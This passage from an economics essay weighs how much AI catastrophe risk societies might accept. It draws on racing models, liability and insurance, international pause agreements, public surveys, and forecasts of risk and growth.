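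The rules also leave open where the candidate probabilities come from. If one expert puts the risk at 1% and another at 30%, a planner might settle on 15.5%, which neither of them believes. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, uses disagreement about AI to introduce this problem. He proves that a utilitarian planner who worries that people's beliefs are mistaken will adopt one person's belief rather than a blend. The weights in a blend would shift with the policy under discussion, so the blended belief would be very sensitive to each policy's possible outcomes.

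The February 2026 revision, renamed *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, keeps this result. Blending becomes possible if people want different things and at least some of them share a belief. Two experts whose ranges run from 0% to 2% and from 20% to 40% share none. Mudekereza's planner also gives more weight to people with narrower ranges, out of respect for their confidence. This seems unwise for AI, because a narrow range may only reflect overconfidence. He applies his method to medical treatment, asset prices and the wider economy, so its implications for AI remain to be calculated.

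Related theorems are just as discouraging. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that a planner has to ignore some people if there is even slight disagreement about which probabilities are most plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the planner can avoid this only if everyone holds the same single belief, not just the same range of probabilities.

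Part of the difficulty is that people can agree for incompatible reasons. Two countries might both favour a race to build AI because each is sure that it would win, and at least one of them is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues showed in 2004 that a planner who disregards this kind of agreement can combine people's beliefs after all. But Mudekereza's planner, who also wants to guard against mistaken beliefs, still can't combine them.

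## Whose tolerance for risk should count?

People would disagree about AI even if they all believed the same probabilities, because some have much more to lose than others. Jones's model leaves out these differences because its planner adds up the welfare of N identical people. Real people differ in income, age and health, and the same model implies very different choices depending on these traits.

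### Rich and poor

In Jones's first model, a person should run the AI only while v(c), the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is below g/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. For an AI that brings 10% growth at a 2% risk, g/δ is 5. The average American's v(c) is 6, so he or she should refuse it. If the risk aversion parameter γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a fraction of the American average. This is below 5 for anyone who consumes less than about 86% of the average, or $34,000 a year. Someone who consumes half the average would want to run the AI for 5.4 years, accepting a 10% chance of extinction over that time.

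A few very rich people raise average consumption, so the typical American may well consume less than 86% of the average. If so, a majority of Americans could favour an AI that Jones's average American would turn down.

Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble, and rich or very risk-averse people to be less willing. His formula gives this result for income, but higher risk aversion makes people more cautious only if they consume more than the average. This table again uses g/δ = 5 and shows consumption as a share of the US average.

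| γ | People gain from AI if they consume less than | v(c) at half the average | v(c) falls to 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 5.3 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 86% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 92% | 1.1 | 48% |

Jones sets v to 6 at average consumption for every value of γ, so a higher γ makes v fall faster as consumption drops below the average and rise faster as it climbs above.

The last column matters because v should never be less than 1. A person who dies also loses the year's consumption, so a year of life must be worth at least that much. Jones credits this point to the economist Sherwin Rosen. With γ = 2, the formula gives a v below 1 for anyone living on less than about $11,400 a year, so it can't describe people in poor countries.

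Under log utility, the risk people are willing to accept can depend on how much they consume. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. At the consumption level of those countries, a year of life is worth 2.1 years of consumption. A person living at that level would want to run the AI for 29 years, at a total extinction risk of 44%, while the average American would not run it at all.

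This contrast depends on the value of life rising faster than income. If it rises in proportion to income, v is 6 for everybody, and rich and poor should tolerate the same risk. If the income elasticity of the value of life is only 0.5, as many American studies suggest, a person with half the average income has a v of 8.5 and should be more cautious than the average American.

### Old and young

When people would want to launch advanced AI also depends on their age. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live 10 more years would launch after about four months, while someone who expects to live 60 more would wait about 13 years. The true gap is probably wider, because the model assumes a constant death rate, which is far too high for the young.

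Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and many of them won't live long enough for a later, safer one. A prioritarian planner, who gives extra weight to the worse off, should therefore launch sooner than one who counts everyone equally. Bostrom thinks people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

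The argument depends on who counts as worse off. Choosing the people with the fewest years left gives priority to the old and favors an earlier launch, while choosing those who have lived the fewest years so far gives priority to the young and favors a later one. Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug.

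He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. He suggests that in rich countries, people now aged about 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. This again favours an earlier launch, though high infant mortality makes the answer less clear in poor countries.

The "full cup" view leads to the opposite conclusion, that the planner should wait much longer. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little, so the extra centuries of life that AI might bring lose most of their value. The old therefore have little at stake, while the young could lose years that matter a great deal.

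Bostrom thinks the view that life after 70 is worth little confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a successful AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence against that view, but it doesn't show that the years from 70 to 80 matter as much as those from 10 to 20.

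Bostrom's case for speed also depends on ranking people by how their lives would go without AI. A planner could instead give priority to whoever ends up worst off. After a failed launch, that would be the children, who would have had the shortest lives. Take a 10-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 and a 75-year-old who would otherwise live to 85, and suppose a successful launch gives each of them another 1,400 years while a failed one kills both. A planner who adds up years would accept up to a 97% risk of failure. If the planner values a life of L years at −1/L, so that extending a life from 10 years to 20 counts eight times as much as extending one from 80 to 160, the highest acceptable risk falls to 20%. Strong priority for short lives can therefore be a reason for caution.

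### Do the poor share in the gains?

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but they might not share the benefits of AI. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who gains. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collects the judgements of more than 270 experts. One warns that AI may destroy jobs while enriching its owners. Another thinks the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

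Suppose the hazard rate is 2% and γ is 2. A person living on half the American average gains only if AI raises their own consumption by at least 5% a year. With log utility instead, someone in the poorest countries needs at least 4.2%. If the economy grows by 10% a year but their own incomes grow by only 3%, both people should oppose AI that they would welcome according to Jones's formula.

Rich countries could share the gains from AI-driven growth by giving up a small share of their income. If they became 50 times richer, 1% of their income would be worth about 25 times what people in the poorest countries consume now, assuming equal populations. But 1% of their income could already do a great deal for the poorest people, and many rich countries don't give that much.

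### Adding up, voting and consent

People differ in how much risk they would accept, so a planner needs a rule for combining their interests. Imagine three groups of equal size. Without AI, welfare is 40 for the poor, 80 for the middle group and 95 for the rich. A successful launch would raise these levels to 80, 100 and 100, and extinction counts as zero. The poor would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%, the middle group 20% and the rich 5%. The table shows the highest risk that each rule would permit, and how these limits change if the poor stay at 40 after a successful launch.

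| Rule | The poor share in the gains | The poor gain nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's welfare | 23% | 10% |
| Add up, counting the poor twice | 29% | 9% |
| Majority vote | 20% | 5% |
| Unanimity | 5% | 0% |

Giving priority to the poor raises the acceptable risk only if they share in the gains. If they don't, it lowers it.

Adding up people's utilities can also change the answer in Jones's own model. Suppose half the population consumes 50% of the average and half consumes 150%, with γ = 2 and g/δ = 5. A planner who adds up their utilities runs the AI, because the poorer half gains more than the richer half loses. The same planner would refuse if everyone consumed the average amount. Jones's cutoffs are for a single average person, so they leave out this effect of inequality, which favours taking more risk provided that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

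A majority vote doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, but it also doesn't reflect how much people stand to lose. The gamble in the example could be far worse for the rich, and the result would be the same.

Requiring unanimous consent protects people from risks they haven't accepted. But among 8 billion people, someone will always refuse, so the rule amounts to a ban on taking the risk. The rule's effect also depends on which option counts as the default. If waiting required everyone's consent, a dying person who hoped for a cure could veto the delay.

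Economists often approve a project that harms some people if the winners could compensate the losers. This test works badly for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. At a launch risk of 10%, the rich group's expected welfare falls from 95 to 90. A successful launch would have to raise their welfare to almost 106 to make up for that, and if utility has a ceiling at 100, no amount of money can do it. The winners could pay before the launch instead, but the rich would have only a short time to enjoy the money, and some of it would come from the poor.

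In nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk after weighing it against the benefits, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. MIT Sloan reports that experts put catastrophic AI risks far above standard thresholds of tolerability, so an agency that applied the usual limits to AI would be very strict. But those limits come from industries whose benefits are much smaller than the ones Jones and Bostrom imagine for AI.

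### When attitudes and beliefs differ

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up welfare. Suppose everyone, including the planner, maximises expected utility and uses the same probabilities. If the planner is also indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, the planner must be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and they matter a great deal when people have different attitudes to risk.

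Adding up people's utilities can let a tiny minority determine how much risk to accept for an immediate singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite. Suppose one person in a million has log utility and everyone else has a γ of 2. Infinite consumption gives that one person infinite utility, which makes the total infinite. A planner who gives that person any weight would therefore accept any risk short of certain extinction, although nearly everyone else would refuse a risk above 7.1%. Giving everyone's utility the same upper limit would prevent this, but the planner would have to choose that limit rather than derive it from people's preferences.

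Disagreement about probabilities causes a different problem. Suppose the rich group in the earlier example thinks the launch risk is 4% and the poor group thinks it is 48%. Both favour the launch, because the rich group's cutoff is 5% and the poor group's is 50%. A planner who averages their beliefs puts the risk at 26%. That is above the 25% cutoff the planner gets by adding up their welfare, so the planner refuses a launch that both groups want. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that planners who combine beliefs and values separately can't generally avoid such conflicts.

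Here the planner may well be right to refuse, because the rich and the poor support the launch for incompatible reasons. The rich would oppose it if they believed what the poor believe.

### Asking the public

A commenter on Haggstrom's blog disputed his guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk for the gains Bostrom describes. The commenter would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that is the closest thing to a test of Haggstrom's guess. Half of them said they would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change. In Bostrom's simplest model, the extra 20 years alone would justify a risk of up to 33% for someone with 40 years left, or up to 26% with the diminishing value he assigns to extra years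 of life.

About 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. Bostrom's planner would reject the ten-year delay. By Bostrom's formula, launching at once gives people an average of 1,330 more years of life, compared with about 1,090 after the delay. The respondents may have been thinking of future generations, or they may not have believed that an earlier launch would save the people who would die during the delay. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

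Answers like these depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel puts at a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. If the half who did not reject the 1% gamble would accept it, at least 44% of respondents wanted aviation-level safety but would also accept a risk 300,000 times higher.

American polls measure opinion on the speed of AI development, not on how much risk is acceptable. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from late September 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The share saying "too fast" was 70% among people under 30 and 60% among those aged 60 and over (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026). Bostrom's model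 predicts an age difference in this direction, but the gap between Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) was more than twice as large.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 American adults from the same month. Most wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely. Their reasons for not stopping included hopes for medical breakthroughs and worries about competition from China. Their views were not closely related to age. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

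People may want to slow AI down because they think it is very dangerous or because they will tolerate very little danger, and these polls can't separate the two reasons. Beliefs clearly matter, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of Americans who expect AI's impact to be very negative say the government has done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expect it to be very positive. Beliefs also vary widely. An earlier survey, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked American adults to estimate the extinction risk themselves. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was 15%.

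Across five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, found that people consider preventing human extinction a priority for society and think it deserves far more resources.

The surveys about AI, however, come from Australia and the United States, two of the richest countries in the world. If Jones is right that people become more cautious as they get richer, Australians and Americans should be among the most cautious, and a global vote could permit considerably more risk than the surveys suggest.

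## Will private developers take too much risk, and what would correct it?

A company can launch a dangerous AI without asking the public how much risk it will accept. Its own risk cutoff is probably higher than the planner's. Suppose a launch is worth V to society if it succeeds and costs society L if it ends in catastrophe. The planner goes ahead while (1 − p)V is larger than pL. A company that keeps a share a of the gains and bears a share b of the loss goes ahead until

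p/(1 − p) = (a/b) × V/L.

The left side is the odds of catastrophe. A company makes the same choice as the planner if its share of the gains equals its share of the loss. If its share of the gains is 50 times its share of the loss, it accepts odds 50 times as high.

The lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. An AI launch would have to be worth about $179 trillion to justify a 5% risk of killing them all. If the company keeps 1% of that, or $1.8 trillion, and can lose at most its own value of $1 trillion, it breaks even at a risk of 64%. Counting the lives of 10,000 owners and employees would lower this only to 62%.

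A company can also take too little risk. If it somehow bore the whole loss but kept only 1% of the gains, it would refuse any risk above about 0.05%.

The people who run AI companies would die in the catastrophe too, and with γ = 2, Jones's formula implies that the very rich should be the most cautious. If these developers go ahead anyway, they may doubt the danger, want fame or power rather than consumption, or expect a rival to launch if they don't.

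### When a rival will launch anyway

Suppose a company values the present situation at 8, winning the race at 10, a rival's win at 2 and catastrophe at 0. If launching carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, launching alone is worth 60% of 10, or 6, so the company would prefer that nobody launch. But if a rival is certain to launch, holding back is worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth 60% of 6 (the average of 10 and 2), or 3.6. In that case, racing is better at any risk below 100%, because the risk reduces both values by the same proportion.

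*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. Everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its harm cancels out when each racer compares its options. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the race more harmful to society but doesn't change how anyone races.

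The expected loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is sure to launch. In the example, if the risk is 40% and each company expects the other to hold back, neither launches. At a 10% risk, launching alone is worth 9, so both launch whatever they expect the other to do, although both would prefer that neither did. The threshold between these outcomes is a 20% risk. Convincing companies that the danger is high can therefore make restraint possible, but they still have to trust each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the claim that racing is in each side's own interest, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

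*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins when the more advanced firm's technology passes what safety can handle. If the firms are level and only slightly past that point, they both pause because safety can soon catch up, but if they are far past it, they both race because the wait would be long. Racing remains possible even if safety can advance almost as fast as the firms.

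### More rivals and better information

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and builds on it. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's s is the chance of avoiding disaster. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

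Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s. To stay in front, the leader can therefore afford a safety level of only

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is barely ahead, it has to give up almost all its safety.

Solving the model with e = 1 and μ = 2, and with capabilities spread evenly over the range, gives these chances of disaster:

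| Teams | They know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | They know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding rivals raises the risk in every column because it shrinks the leader's advantage. Risk also rises when teams know where they stand. Two teams that know they are nearly tied can each secure the win by cutting safety slightly, so they keep undercutting each other. Teams that don't know their position only modestly improve their chance of winning when they give up safety. Halving the enmity between teams lowers the 42% risk to 23%.

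More information can also reduce the risk, though. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams create a 56% risk if each knows only its own capability and a 42% risk if each knows both capabilities.

### How much faster does a race go?

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm suffers from the catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

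Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race, using the same three-company scenario as his work on pauses. A company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. If one rule set the pace for all the companies, they would jointly accept the delay for a risk reduction of only r.

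The two hurdles differ for two reasons. A company that speeds up ignores what the added danger would cost the other companies, and it takes some of their chance of the prize. Under a common rule nobody gains a lead, so hurrying wins no prizes. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the racing hurdle is 8.3% a month, 33 times the joint one. Gan's results are:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Months of development | Risk of catastrophe |
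|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three, if speed did not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The table isn't evidence that real companies race this hard, because Gan chose κ to make three companies pick the 50% in the first row. The split between causes also depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it when companies already take full account of the danger they create closes only 39%. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If that risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the companies choose the assumed speed,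 so Gan's calibration fails at AI researchers' median estimates of 5% to 10%.

Gan's common rule serves the companies' joint profits and leaves out customers' gains and everyone else's deaths. A planner who wanted to save people now alive would move slightly faster than the rule prescribes. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year would add only about 0.2 percentage points a month to the hurdle, leaving it far below 8.3%.

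One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the 0.06% in the table, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The result is more hopeful in the Chicago model, where a firm that can credibly promise to move cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value. Otherwise, rivals speed up.

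### Making developers pay

Economists usually correct such gaps by charging for the expected harm. For a 1% risk to all Americans, the charge would be $34 trillion, which no company could pay. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would be $34 billion, which a very large company might be able to pay. A tax on risk would therefore let companies pay to take tiny risks but effectively ban larger ones. The regulator would also need to know the probability of harm to set the tax.

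The government could tax speed instead. By Gan's figures, a fee of about 2.7% of a company's expected value for each month earlier it arrived would remove its incentive to move faster than the common rule. That figure depends on κ, which nobody has measured. A tax on using AI could slow adoption in the sectors where Acemoglu and Lensman's planner would wait longest, but it would not help if building the system is itself dangerous.

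Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens, but after extinction no one would be left to sue them. The damages from a smaller disaster can also exceed what a company owns. At $10 million per death, a company worth $1 trillion can compensate for at most 100,000 deaths, and further deaths would not increase what it pays.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for harms that people survive but that could easily have been much worse. If near misses are 100 times as likely as the disaster itself, each near miss should carry a penalty of a hundredth of the disaster's cost. The penalty would be $100 billion for a disaster that would kill a million people and $34 trillion for one that would kill every American, so this method also fails at the extreme. It would fail, too, if no near miss came before the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic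 Risk* argues that even clear warnings are unlikely to help, because surviving a smaller disaster would not make the prize for winning any less attractive.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for requiring AI companies to insure against catastrophe. Insurers would then demand minimum safety measures. Unlike developers, they don't have to choose between safety research and research that keeps them ahead of competitors. Developers can't ignore a premium due this year, but they may give little thought to a rare liability when falling behind is the more obvious threat to their survival.

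An insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, however, because it would never have to pay. If its largest possible payout is $100 billion, it also has no financial reason to care whether an accident kills 10,000 people or 10 million. Compulsory insurance would reduce the risk of extinction only if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent the worst ones.

### Rules on safety and speed

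Safety standards and testing act before any harm occurs, so they don't depend on anyone surviving to collect damages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that approval and testing alone are not enough, because developers can still choose designs that are too risky for society. In their model, adding liability comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap, even if developers can't pay for all the damage. That result is less reassuring for extinction, after which developers would face no liability, than for harms like fraud or market crashes.

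In a race, companies also offset some of the safety gained from a standard. In Gan's model, when safety research rises from 5% to 25% of computing power, companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing power that had served customers. The risk falls only to 54%, but it would be 4% if the companies also followed a common rule on speed.

Subsidies run into the same problem. Suppose that spending the 1% of GDP Jones recommends made safety research 25% more productive. If companies kept developing AI at the same speed, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by speeding up, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

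A windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, weakens the incentive to race by making the prize smaller. In Gan's model, cutting the winner's prize by two-thirds reduces capability research from 50% to 8% of computing power and lowers the risk to 49%, a larger improvement than quintupling safety research. The clause works only if it can be enforced against a company that may by then be the most powerful in the world.

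Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published every advance in capabilities, because none could get ahead. This is consistent with the Armstrong model, in which knowing who is ahead can intensify a race, because sharing the work removes the lead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who want to misuse them, and Gan's model doesn't account for misuse, only misalignment.

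Governments could limit computing power instead. The limit would have to be severe, since cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of a growing stock of chips delays the final system by only four months, from 18 months to 22. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so limiting computing power might make it less safe.

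Rules also differ in what inspectors have to check. In Gan's comparison of pacing rules, inspectors enforcing a minimum share for safety research have to classify what the chips are doing. To enforce a ceiling on risk, they have to measure the hazard itself, which is much harder.

### Agreements between countries

A national rule can make the world more dangerous if another country keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a country six months behind the leader to its scenario. A monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. But it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down only when its systems are already very dangerous, and the other country catches up with systems that are just as dangerous. A rule that sets aside 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety throughout lowers the global risk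 to 41%.

A joint pause avoids this problem if neither country cheats. In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. Inspectors catch cheating at a rate of m a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of escaping detection satisfies

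e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1)/(3.2 − 1) = 68%.

A 32% chance of getting caught is therefore enough. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from avoiding the race. Given both conditions, the agreement works only if w is at least 6.9 months.

Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats later advances faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The agreement stops working after 18.9 months, even though neither country has openly advanced. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

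| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Never works |

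The dates depend on the payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values he places on survival and strategic control. If he uses the risks from his own scenario, in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so the threat to restart does not deter cheating. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still build the final system first.

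Monitoring that removes the incentive to cheat also gives limited protection against a government that cheats anyway. If the chance of detection is 32%, about two in three such attempts would succeed.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies say they are "committed to doing this", but the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

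The accord therefore relies on safety standards and testing, and doesn't tax risk, require insurance or limit the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, but his model almost guarantees this result because audit findings in the model can't change how dangerous companies think AI is. In the two-company example, evidence that raised the perceived risk from 10% to 40% would make a mutual pause possible. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so one company might never see the evidence that alarmed another.

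A common limit on speed would raise legal questions that the accord largely avoids. Under American competition law, the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting rather than banning them outright. It is less clear how the law would treat competitors who agreed to improve their products more slowly, and even the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. If a law imposed the limit, the companies would not need to agree on one. The accord suggests that its measures might become law over time, but a law containing only those measures would still let every company develop AI as fast as it liked.

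## How far can the numbers, and the method, be trusted?

Gan's models of racing start from a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the median AI researcher puts it at 5% or 10%. Jones assumes AI would raise growth to 10% a year, and Growiec and Prettner assume 30%. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and the models' advice cannot be more reliable than the inputs are.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

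Growiec and Prettner collect several estimates of the risk. Superforecasters put it at 0.38%. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the average estimate in March 2026 was a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100. AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, have mentioned figures of 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has said about 50%.

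Estimates of AI risk from surveys and from the forecasting platform Metaculus may both be biased. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. Metaculus users face no penalty for wrongly predicting that humanity will survive, because no one would be alive to score the forecast.

People who estimate the risk are also answering different questions. Some estimates cover only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control. Some cover everything up to 2100, and others assume that human-level AI has already arrived. A risk cutoff applies to the risk from launching the system. If someone sees a 50% chance that powerful AI will arrive and a 5% chance that it will arrive and kill everyone, the risk from launching it is 5% divided by 50%, or 10%.

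Disagreement about how likely AI is to take over explains part of the gap between the superforecasters and the company heads. Growiec and Prettner made up probabilities for their four steps to match each published estimate. AI has a 2% chance of taking over in their version of the superforecasters' 0.38% and an 80% chance in their version of Musk's 10% to 20%, but the risk of doom once AI has taken over is 19% in both. If that is roughly how the two sides think, evidence that powerful AI was close would bring their estimates closer, even if neither side learned anything new about whether AI can be made safe.

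Growiec and Prettner cite a 2025 study by Field, who found that experts disagree partly because some know the main arguments about AI safety much better than others. He also found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Experts might disagree less if they all knew the arguments, but people who already worry about AI probably read more about its dangers, so it's hard to tell whether the reading causes the worry or results from it.

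### How much growth could AI bring?

At the low end of the growth estimates, Daron Acemoglu calculated in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In a 2023 survey of European economists, 64% chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to between 4% and 6% a year over the next decade, though many of them commented that they expected a smaller increase. The other 36% expected no change. Growiec and Prettner use forecasts at the high end, with growth of 30% a year or more.

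The main dispute is over how much work will still need people. Suppose that AI can do half of all work, and that this half is a poor substitute for the other half (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Even if AI does its half in unlimited amounts for free, total output only doubles, because it is limited by the half that people do. If AI can do all the work, including research and management, output can grow as fast as people can build computers and robots. According to Jones, in a standard model where growth comes from new ideas, growth of 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

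This dispute over growth forecasts matters less to a cautious planner than to one with log utility, who has to know which forecast is right. For the cautious planner (γ = 2), Jones's formula gives a cutoff for acceptable risk of 1.5% if growth is 3% a year, 4.9% if it is 10% and 6.3% if it is 30%. The cutoff for a single, immediate doubling of output is 3.7%. With log utility, the cutoffs are about 7%, 36% and 67% for the three growth rates and 9% for the doubling.

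Acemoglu's growth forecast would justify almost no risk. With γ = 2, an AI that made everyone 1% richer forever would be worth a risk of about 1 in 1,300. But the gains and the danger come from the same abilities, so combining a sceptic's growth forecast with a pessimist's risk estimate produces a case against AI that neither of them believes. Combining an enthusiast's growth forecast with the superforecasters' risk estimate makes the opposite mistake and favours AI too much.

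### Evidence from interest rates

Investors have money at stake in the future, so their behaviour might be a better guide than surveys. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for their beliefs in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push rates up. In the simplest model, the real rate is

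r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and δ is the yearly hazard rate. With log utility and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Either investors think transformative AI is unlikely in that time, or they are badly underestimating it. Low rates were still a puzzle in March 2026, when Halperin discussed in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why they didn't yet reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

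The evidence for the link between growth and interest rates is fairly good but comes from ordinary times. Using forecasts for up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, ten-year real rates rose by about half a point on average. But in most of their regressions, expected growth explained less than a tenth of the variation in rates. The evidence on danger is weaker. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. This fits the theory but doesn't show how investors would respond to a danger that everyone shared.

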